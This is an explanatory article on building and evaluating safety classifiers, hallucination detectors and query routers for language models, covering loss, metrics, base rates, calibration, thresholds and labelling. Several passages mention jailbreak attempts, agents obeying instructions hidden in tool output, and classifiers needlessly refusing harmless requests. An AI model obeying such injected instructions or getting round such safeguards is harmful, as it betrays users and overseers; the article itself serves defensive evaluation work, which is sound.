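# Training and Evaluating Safety Classifiers, Hallucination Detectors and Query Routers for Language Models

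## What the three classifiers do and how they are scored

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chat assistant built on one usually also contains several smaller programs, many of which are classifiers, meaning they assign a piece of text to one of a fixed number of classes. A safety classifier (or guardrail, or guard model) labels a prompt, a response or a whole exchange as allowed or harmful under a written policy. A hallucination detector flags statements in an answer that are false or that the given source does not support. A query router determines where a query goes. An intent router assigns the query to one of a fixed set of purposes, each handled differently, and a model router chooses which language model answers it, usually to save money.

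*Gen AI Applications in Amazon Pharmacy*, by Chen and Pais, describes an assistant of this kind for customer support. It launched in March 2024, answers from retrieved documents, and cut contacts with human support by 11%. Amazon also has a related tool that helps its own staff answer questions. A separate model, trained on staff feedback, validates the tool's answers, and staff still review everything before they speak with a customer.

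In a simpler, invented example, a customer asks a pharmacy's assistant, "How many of these paracetamol tablets can I take in a day?" The intent router has classes for delivery, billing and medicines, and sends the message to medicines. The safety classifier then scores it. The question is harmless, but it shares most of its words with one that someone planning an overdose might ask, so the score may well fall in the middle. If the message passes, the assistant retrieves the leaflet for the customer's tablets and gives it to the language model with the question. The model writes, "No more than eight in 24 hours. You can drink alcohol with them." The leaflet contains the limit of eight, but nothing in it permits alcohol. The hallucination detector, which receives the leaflet, the question and the answer, should flag the second sentence. The assistant can then withhold the answer or bring in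 a pharmacist.

Each of these checks has the same form. The classifier takes an input x, which is one or more texts, and computes a score s(x), usually between 0 and 1. A developer sets a threshold, and when the score reaches it, the system blocks, warns or hands over. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, describes almost the same setup in one record, which has fields for a score, a threshold and an action (blocked or none). That score measures how well the source supports the answer, so the system acts when the score is below the threshold. In an example from AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a threshold of 0.7 blocks every answer that scores below 0.7. An intent router differs only in that it scores each class and picks the highest, and it can reject a query if no class scores high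 enough.

### Learning the score from labelled examples

Developers obtain s(x) by supervised learning. They collect examples with the correct label attached, let the classifier score them, and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) so that the scores move towards the labels. This needs a measure of how wrong a score is, and the usual one is cross-entropy. For a label y of 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless) and a predicted probability p of harm, the loss on one example is

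L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.

Suppose the pharmacy's training data contain a request for opioids without a prescription (y = 1) and the paracetamol question (y = 0), and that partway through training the classifier gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 on the opioid request and −ln(1 − 0.6) = 0.92 on the paracetamol question, for an average of 0.57. Training lowers the loss by following its slope downward. For each message, the slope with respect to the logit, the raw score that a sigmoid function converts to a value between 0 and 1, is p − y. This is −0.2 for the opioid request and +0.6 for the paracetamol question, so the slope is three times as steep for the question the classifier got wrong. If each logit moved by exactly that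 amount against the slope, the probabilities would become 0.83 and 0.45 and the average loss would fall to 0.39. In practice the two scores cannot move independently, because both come from the same weights. Lowering the score of the paracetamol question also lowers the scores of similar messages, including some that really do concern an overdose.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes in comparing it with the squared error. If the classifier had given the paracetamol question 0.99, the cross-entropy loss would have been 4.61 instead of 0.92, while the squared error, which can never exceed 1, would have been 0.98 instead of 0.36. For a router with many classes, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. Classifiers that score an answer while the model is still writing it need modified versions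 of this loss.

A classifier with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore split their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose between versions and set the threshold, and the test set only for the final measurement. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for routing questions about law, finance and health. It uses 9,611 legal questions for training, 2,402 for validation and 2,987 for testing, or roughly 64, 16 and 20%.

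Randomly splitting data into training and test sets is not always enough. Hallucination datasets often contain several questions about the same document, and a classifier has an unfair advantage if a document from its training data reappears in the test. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) avoided this by removing every test example that shared a passage or a question with the labelled examples its method relied on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) went further and drew validation and test data from different kinds of traffic, so that a threshold tuned on the validation data could not do well on the test data just because the two were similar.

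### Encoders, generative classifiers and probes

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and outputs lists of numbers instead of new text. Every word can influence how the model represents every other word. Developers add a classification head, a small network that converts those numbers into a score for each class. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built a guard of this type with 0.3 billion parameters (also called weights). It takes the message and the names of the possible labels as input, and produces both a verdict and the categories of harm in a single pass. On short inputs it took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard more than twenty times its size that writes its verdict as text.

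The older approach among guards built on large language models is to write the verdict as text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) trained a model that receives a policy and a conversation and writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories violated if unsafe. The model computes a probability for every word it could write first, and these probabilities can be used to produce a score. *TWGuard* (2026) follows this design and takes the probability p of the first word as the score if the word is "unsafe", and 1 − p if it is "safe", so a "safe" written with probability 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. Recent guards still work this way. *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B* writes its label without a classification head, and the guard in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) turns a yes-or-no question about the content into a score by comparing the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and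 "no".

A probe is a small classifier that doesn't need a second language model. It is trained on activations, the intermediate values that the assistant's own model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) while processing a message. The simplest version that Kramár and colleagues tested takes a weighted sum of each token's activations and averages the sums over the message. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports about 4 milliseconds for a probe that shares the main model's pass, compared with 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate guard models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed probes now running in Google's Gemini, put the cost at less than a ten-thousandth of asking a language model for a verdict.

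A probe works only with the model and layer it was trained on. The software in *Undercurrent* (2026) therefore saves the layer and token position with each trained probe, so that the live version takes its input from the same place. A training run there took about four minutes on a laptop, nearly all of it spent collecting activations.

### Counting the errors

Say the pharmacy tests its safety classifier on 200 messages, of which human reviewers have labelled 20 as harmful.

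| Score s(x) | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 12 | 2 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.9 | 4 | 7 |
| Below 0.5 | 4 | 171 |
| Total | 20 | 180 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags everything in the top two rows. The confusion matrix then has four counts: 16 true positives (harmful and flagged), 9 false positives (harmless but flagged), 4 false negatives (harmful but missed) and 171 true negatives (harmless and passed). The standard metrics are ratios of these counts.

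| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful messages that the classifier flags | 16 / 20 | 0.80 |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 16 / 25 | 0.64 |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless messages that the classifier flags | 9 / 180 | 0.05 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 0.71 |

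Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, is 93.5% here, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 90%. In its guidance on metrics, Google advises against using accuracy for data this imbalanced and suggests choosing between the other metrics based on which kind of error does more harm.

F1 has a limitation too, because it doesn't count true negatives. If the pharmacy added 820 easy harmless messages to the test and the classifier passed them all, the false-positive rate would fall from 5% to 0.9%, but F1 would stay at 0.71.

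F1 also depends on which class is treated as the class of interest. The figure of 0.71 is for "harmful". For "harmless", there are 171 hits, 4 false alarms and 9 misses, which gives an F1 of 0.96. Macro-averaging takes the plain mean over the classes, here 0.84. The software library scikit-learn calls the single-class score "f1" and the macro-average "f1_macro", but published tables often print just "F1". Zaratiana and colleagues report macro-averaged F1, so their average of 87.7 on harmful prompts is not comparable with a harmful-class F1 from another source. Macro-averaging is often fairer for routers because it gives a rare class, such as customers reporting a bad reaction, the same weight as the much more common delivery questions.

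All of these numbers depend on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is and how rare harmful messages are in real traffic. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table contains 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs. Each of the 12 harmful messages in the top row scores above 178 harmless ones and ties with 2, which contributes 179 points per message. Each of the 4 in the middle row scores above 171 and ties with 7, contributing 174.5. Each of the 4 in the bottom row only ties with 171, contributing 85.5. The total is 3,188, and dividing by 3,600 gives an AUROC of 0.89. Exact scores would break the ties and shift this figure somewhat.

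For comparison, the probes in *Undercurrent* separated toxic from harmless comments with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85. An AUROC in that range may not be good enough for blocking. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* tested the guard ShieldGemma on a mix of harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful. Its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.86, but at a threshold that flagged only 1% of the harmless prompts, it caught 15 to 31% of the harmful ones.

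### What makes a label correct

The three tasks use the same methods, but they differ in what makes a label correct.

Whether content is harmful depends on the policy it is judged against. Mistral points out that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. Inan and colleagues built this into their training data by taking harmful examples, deleting the violated categories from the policy text in the input, and changing the label to "safe" while leaving the conversation unchanged. If the safety classifier misses a harmful request, the pharmacy's assistant may help somebody plan an overdose. A worried parent asking about a maximum dose gets a refusal if the classifier wrongly flags the question.

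Whether an answer is a hallucination depends on the evidence it is checked against. In one AWS example, a bank document lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the answer gives it as the card's transaction charge. The answer is wrong even though the number is in the source, and inspecting the answer alone would not reveal the error. Ronchetti used the same method to detect harmful prompts and hallucinations, comparing each new text with 100 labelled examples using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what a text is about. On long harmful prompts, the method reached an AUROC of about 0.76 to 0.81. On hallucinations it stayed between 0.46 and 0.56, close to guessing, at every length. The subject of a message is a strong clue to whether it is harmful, but supported and unsupported answers to the same question have the same subject.

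*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a medical assistant whose checking step searches regulators' records. In its example, the assistant recommends rofecoxib for osteoarthritis, and the check rejects the recommendation because the drug was withdrawn in 2004 over cardiovascular risks. Missing a hallucination like this could injure a patient, whereas a false alarm discards a correct answer and takes up some of a pharmacist's time.

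The right route depends on what the available departments or models can do. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* describes a router that predicts how well each of two models would answer a prompt, and switches from the default model only if the other's predicted advantage exceeds a set margin. Replacing one of the models with a better one changes the correct route for many prompts. Most routing errors do little harm, such as when a customer waits in the wrong queue or an expensive model answers a question that a small one could have handled. Some cause more serious problems later. For example, if the router sends a question about side effects to the delivery desk, the assistant may retrieve delivery documents and write an answer that they fully support, and a detector that checks only for support will not flag it.

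## Turning a score into a decision: thresholds, calibration and rare events

One in ten messages in the pharmacy's test was harmful, but in real traffic the share may be one in several thousand. At that rate, almost all of a classifier's alarms can be false, even if it did well on its test.

### Rare events and precision

Suppose a safety classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its developer tests it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, then runs it on a million requests, 100 of them harmful. The last column below shows the same million requests after the developer raises the threshold to cut the false-positive rate to 0.05%. It assumes recall stays at 90%, which is optimistic.

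| | Balanced test, rate 1% | Million requests, rate 1% | Million requests, rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 1,000 | 999,900 | 999,900 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,999 | 500 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The classifier is equally good in the first two columns, but the million requests contain 9,999 harmless messages for every harmful one. Wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless messages produces about 10,000 false flags, far more than the 90 correct ones.

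The general formula follows from counting. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N requests, πN are harmful and the classifier flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)].

The ratio of correct flags to false alarms, [π / (1 − π)] × (r / f), is often easier to work with. Raising recall from 90% to 100% increases this ratio by only a ninth, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% multiplies it by 20. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms in a million requests.

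Psychologists call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that try to predict harmful behaviour before it happens, therefore reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8% alongside the miss rate. None of the models it covers had both high enough precision and a low enough miss rate for reliable use.

The effect is just as large for hallucination detectors. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that check whether the references in a paper are real. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. A little over half of the test references were hallucinated, so its precision was 92%. At a base rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions, its precision falls to about 16%, the highest among the independent tools. They recommend that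 a person check each flag, because flagging a reference amounts to accusing a named author.

### What F1, AUROC and recall at a fixed rate leave out

F1 depends on the base rate of the test set. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.89 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.63, because Sonnet caught 91.6% of the hallucinated references. But Sonnet also flagged 16.1% of the real ones. Recomputing F1 from each model's detection and false-positive rates at a base rate of 2% reverses the ranking, with 0.19 for Sonnet and 0.24 for Gemini. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, even when false positives and missed cases are not equally harmful.

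AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages over every possible threshold, so it can hide poor recall at a low false-positive rate, as it did for ShieldGemma. In an extreme case, 8% of harmless messages score above every harmful message and the other 92% score below every harmful message. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless messages catches no harmful ones.

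Something close to this extreme has happened with real data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained probes to predict whether an AI agent would obey instructions an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks on which the agent obeyed. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC counted each attempt separately, while the 5% budget covered ten attempts at the same task.

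That difference in units matters for any classifier that runs repeatedly. If each check has a false-positive rate f and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With a 5% rate and ten checks, that chance is 40%. Even a rate of 0.05% per message becomes 0.5% over a ten-message conversation.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is usually the most informative of these metrics, because it describes a threshold that someone might choose. It still omits the base rate, so "90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate" describes both of the first two columns in the table. It also depends on which harmless examples the developer used, and the threshold may give a different false-positive rate on new data. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-positive rate on one set of tasks, but two monitors then gave false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of the test tasks.

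### Calibrated probabilities

A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a reliable probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often messages are harmful, so that, for example, 80% of the messages it scores 0.8 are harmful.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A classifier's confidence in a message is the probability it gave to whichever label it chose. The evaluator sorts messages into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct labels, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

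ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of messages in bin m and N is the total. Say 800 messages have an average confidence of 97% and the classifier gets 90% of them right, while another 200 have an average confidence of 70% and it gets 65% right. The ECE is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 percentage points.

A low ECE means little when harmful messages are rare. Suppose the classifier in the table's middle column gave each of its 10,089 flagged requests a 0.8 probability of harm, and its probabilities for all other requests were perfect. Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful, so 0.8 is far too high. But flagged requests make up only 1% of the traffic, so the ECE would be no more than 0.8 points, well below the 5 points under which Kim and colleagues treat an ECE as excellent.

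*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models. The lowest average ECE of any model was 14.4 points on prompts and 11.4 on responses, and overconfidence was common. On prompts designed to evade safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9 points, so a guard can label prompts accurately and still give poor probabilities. Some newer guards are much better calibrated on familiar material. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) found that the small guard Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had an ECE of 2 to 9 points on standard prompt and response benchmarks, but 40 to 49 points on agent logs and on tasks where the policy is supplied with the input.

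Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides the classifier's logit z by a single number T before the sigmoid function σ turns it into a probability:

p = σ(z / T).

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, so with T = 2 a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The order of the scores doesn't change and nothing crosses 0.5, so the AUROC and the decisions at a threshold of 0.5 remain the same. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in p = σ(az + b). The extra term b shifts all the logits up or down, which can correct a classifier that consistently overestimates harm.

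How well these repairs work depends on how closely the validation data match real use. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small dataset and applied it to the others. This lowered the original Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts only from 28.5 to 26.3 points, and raised the average ECE of another guard, MD-Judge, on responses from 11.4 to 14.5. Pham and colleagues had more success by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. On the unfamiliar formats, their guard had an ECE of 6 to 10 points with this term, compared with 12 to 22 with temperature scaling.

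A change in the base rate also breaks calibration, but the developer can correct this exactly if harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before and only their proportions differ. With a base rate of π′ in the validation data and π in real traffic, the developer adds ln[π / (1 − π)] − ln[π′ / (1 − π′)] to each logit. Going from a balanced validation set to one harmful request in 10,000 means subtracting 9.21. A message with a 99% probability of being harmful on the balanced data then has a probability of just under 1%.

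### Weighing false alarms against misses

With a calibrated probability p, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless message and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

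(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, or equivalently p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If the pharmacy considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99%. It should flag a message with a 3% probability of harm, because if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.97 if it flags the message and 3 if it doesn't.

With the same costs and a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier saves 9,000 units over the million requests by preventing 90 misses, but its false alarms cost 9,999 units, so the pharmacy would be better off without it. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the false alarms cost only 500 units.

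Some evaluations consider only one side of this comparison. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ranked 14 guards by recall, reasoning that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. That may be true of a single error, but false alarms can outnumber misses by thousands to one. The top-ranked model, Qwen Guard, caught 84% of the harmful prompts and, according to the published confusion matrix, flagged 46% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from a dataset built to study toxic language, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, but few services could tolerate a rate close to 46%.

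The cost rule is hard to apply in practice because it requires a value for c_FN. Gao formulates the problem both as minimizing costs and as maximizing detection within a limit on false alarms, and uses the second formulation because the experiments did not measure the costs.

### Choosing a threshold in practice

Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.5 is right only if the probabilities are calibrated and the two errors are equally bad. Guards that write their verdict as text effectively use this threshold by default, since they normally write "unsafe" when that word is more probable than "safe". Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which its operator can count as either safe or unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe instead of safe, recall rose from 47% to 84%, and the published precision figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 7% to 46%. An operator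 who wants a setting between these two needs the underlying probabilities.

A threshold that suits one model can also work poorly for another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold across the models, and one model's F1 fell by 28 points when it used another's threshold. The model that ranked cases best was also the worst calibrated.

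Many developers instead set the threshold for a target false-positive rate. They score a large set of harmless messages and place the threshold so that only the target share reaches it. With 10,000 messages and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, assuming no ties. This method doesn't require calibrated probabilities, and developers need harmful examples only to measure recall. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for two of Anthropic's safety systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's production traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that the rate at a fixed threshold can also change after an update to the underlying model.

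The system can also abstain on uncertain cases by using two thresholds. It passes messages below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person for review. The cost rule sets both thresholds. If a review costs c_R and the reviewer is always right, review has a lower expected cost than passing when p × c_FN > c_R, and a lower expected cost than blocking when (1 − p) × c_FP > c_R. With costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.2 for a review, every message with a probability of harm between 0.2% and 80% should go to review.

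If a reviewer spent a minute on every flag in the million-request example, the 10,089 flags at a 1% false-positive rate would take 168 hours and turn up 90 harmful requests. The 590 flags at a rate of 0.05% would take about 10 hours. Better calibration can also shorten the review queue. On the three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, Pham and colleagues' guard was confident enough to classify 73 to 78% of cases without review. Without the calibration term in its training, it classified only 34 to 42%, and kept its F1 high on those cases by leaving the rest for review.

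### Setting two thresholds together in Constitutional Classifiers

Many systems check both the prompt and the answer, so the share of harmless conversations they stop depends on both thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic system with an input classifier that checks the prompt and an output classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it. Either can stop the exchange. If each wrongly stopped 0.3% of harmless conversations, together they would stop between 0.3% and 0.6%, depending on how often they flagged the same ones.

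Sharma and colleagues therefore tried many combinations of the two thresholds and measured the whole system each time. They kept only the combinations that met limits on three kinds of harmless traffic:

| Harmless traffic | Limit on false positives |
|---|---|
| WildChat conversations with several turns | At most 0.5 points more than without the classifiers |
| Single-turn WildChat queries | At most 5% |
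| OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models tend to refuse needlessly | At most 5 points more than without the classifiers |

Of the remaining combinations, they chose the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Two of the limits apply to the increase in false positives because the language model already refuses some harmless requests on its own.

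An earlier prototype, with thresholds chosen for robustness, had refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The new system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The improvement over the prototype cannot be attributed to the thresholds alone, because Sharma and colleagues also changed the training data and narrowed the target to chemical weapons.

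Limiting the false-positive rate across broad categories of traffic can still allow a high rate for a small group of users. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. They could therefore wrongly flag a chemist's questions much more often than the average user's.

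### How many examples a rate of 0.05% requires

Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial. This figure includes correct flags, but it is close to the false-positive rate if harmful requests are rare enough. Measuring a rate this low takes many harmless examples, because the system will flag only about one in 2,000. The table gives exact binomial 95% confidence intervals.

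| Harmless examples | False alarms | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.016 to 0.117% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 0.037 to 0.066% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | 0.046 to 0.055% |

A test with 1,000 harmless examples, like the balanced one above, cannot distinguish a false positive rate of 0.05% from one several times higher. Even with 10,000 examples, the rate is uncertain enough that precision in the million-request example could be anywhere from 7% to 36%.

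To estimate the rate f to within a relative margin e, a developer needs roughly n = 1.96² × (1 − f) / (f × e²) examples. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value (e = 0.2) therefore takes about 192,000 examples. The 0.38-point increase that Sharma and colleagues measured corresponds to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the same method gives an interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

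Showing that the rate is below 0.05% can take fewer examples if the classifier flags none of them. If the true rate is f, the chance of no flags in n independent examples is (1 − f)^n. This falls to 5% when n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is about 5,990 for a rate of 0.05%. But a classifier whose true rate is just below 0.05% has only about a 5% chance of passing this test, so a classifier is likely to pass only if its true rate is well below the limit. Gao uses the same formula to decide whether there is enough data to set a threshold. A 5% limit requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks, and a 10% limit requires at least 29. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it.

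The threshold also varies with the sample used to set it. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports this variation for a detector of hidden marks in AI output. Over 20 random splits of the same data into 200 and 800 examples, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate gave rates between 2.4% and 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If the threshold came from 200 unmarked examples and the test used the other 800, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

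## How safety labels are defined and produced

Recall and the false-positive rate measure a classifier against labels that people or other models assigned. Each label depends on what the policy prohibits, which part of the conversation the label covers, how severe the harm must be to count, and how the developer settled disagreements between annotators. Changing any of these can turn a correct flag into a false positive.

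### From a written policy to a label

A policy usually starts by dividing harm into categories. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) uses eight for its guard model, Qwen3Guard: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright. A ninth, jailbreaks, applies only to prompts. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 categories for the gaming platform Roblox, including soliciting donations and directing users to other platforms.

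A category name alone doesn't determine how to label most hard cases. If someone asks a chat assistant, "How many paracetamol tablets is too many?", two services with a self-harm category could reasonably give the question opposite labels.

| | Online pharmacy | Support service for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm rule | Flag a stated wish to self-harm or a request for a method | Flag any question about dangerous amounts of a drug |
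| Reason for the rule | Customers need to know the limit to stay below it | A counsellor should see every possible warning sign |
| Label for the question | Allowed | Harmful |

A classifier that flags the question raises a false alarm at the pharmacy, and one that allows it misses a harmful message at the support service. Both labels are correct, so collecting more labels would not resolve the conflict.

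Short definitions cause similar conflicts within a single category. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (Cisco, 2026) had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations under six definitions of each category, four of them from published taxonomies. For non-violent crime, the labels under any two definitions differed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the pair. For hate speech, a much narrower category, they differed on 3 to 20. Berlin and Swanda replaced the usual one- or two-sentence definition with a document for each category. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long and contains exceptions, decision rules and worked examples.

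### Labelling the prompt, the response or the whole exchange

The paracetamol question has one label under each policy, but each answer to it needs a separate label. A refusal is harmless, whereas a description of overdose methods would be harmful under either policy.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how far prompt labels and response labels diverge. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another language model judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but the judge labelled only 3.7% of the 41,944 responses harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on only 50.5% of the pairs. Response labels also varied by model, with at least one model responding harmfully to 509 of the prompts but all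 seven doing so for only 18.

Part of this gap comes from how "malicious" is defined. By the published counts, 84% of the malicious prompts come from datasets that use the word to mean prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions. An injection that gets a chatbot to recite a poem is malicious by that definition, even though the exchange does no harm. The comparison therefore changes both the unit judged and the definition of harm.

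Berlin and Swanda judge the whole conversation and give it two labels, one for harmful intent and one for harmful content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the assistant refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to contain abuse, the conversation can have harmful content without harmful intent. With separate labels, a public chatbot could block only harmful content, while a company's security team could also keep a record of harmful intent.

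### Severity and disagreement between annotators

Many policies also grade severity. Qwen has three levels (safe, controversial and unsafe), *Paved with True Intents* (2026) has four, and *IndicSafeEval* (2026) scores responses from 1 to 5. Finer scales record more detail but are harder to apply consistently. In *IndicSafeEval*, people and a language model agreed better when the five scores were reduced to safe or unsafe. A developer who trains a two-class guard on graded labels must decide which levels count as harmful.

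Annotators also need rules for recurring hard cases. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) told its annotators to treat discussion of a risk as safe unless the response recommended the dangerous action or made it seem normal. Under that rule, a pharmacist's warning about overdoses is labeled safe even though it describes the danger.

When annotators still disagree, researchers need a way to settle on a single label. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had two people label 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled disputes. Roblox used three policy experts for its test set and required two of them to agree on a label. A more cautious rule is to label an item harmful if any annotator does.

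The rule for combining annotators' votes affects both kinds of error. Suppose three annotators work independently, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and misses 20% of harmful ones. A majority vote wrongly flags 0.7% of the harmless messages and misses 10.4% of the harmful ones. If one vote is enough to flag a message, the misses fall to 0.8%, but 14.3% of the harmless messages are wrongly flagged. Real annotators often make the same mistakes, which shrinks the differences between the rules.

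### Measuring agreement

Annotators can agree on a large share of items simply because most items are harmless. Two people checked 1,050 of Mishra and colleagues' prompt-response pairs and agreed on 972, or 92.6%. But one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103, and labels assigned at random with those frequencies would agree about 78% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the items:

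α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two people disagreed on 78 pairs, so D_o is 78 / 1,050 = 0.074. Together they assigned 264 harmful and 1,836 harmless labels. The chance that two labels drawn from this pool differ is

D_e = 2 × 264 × 1,836 / (2,100 × 2,099) = 0.220.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.074 / 0.220 = 0.66, so the two annotators disagreed about a third as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for exactly two annotators, uses each person's own label frequencies and also comes to 0.66 here. Alpha also works for larger groups, and it rises to 0.72 when the third annotator is the language model that labelled the full dataset.

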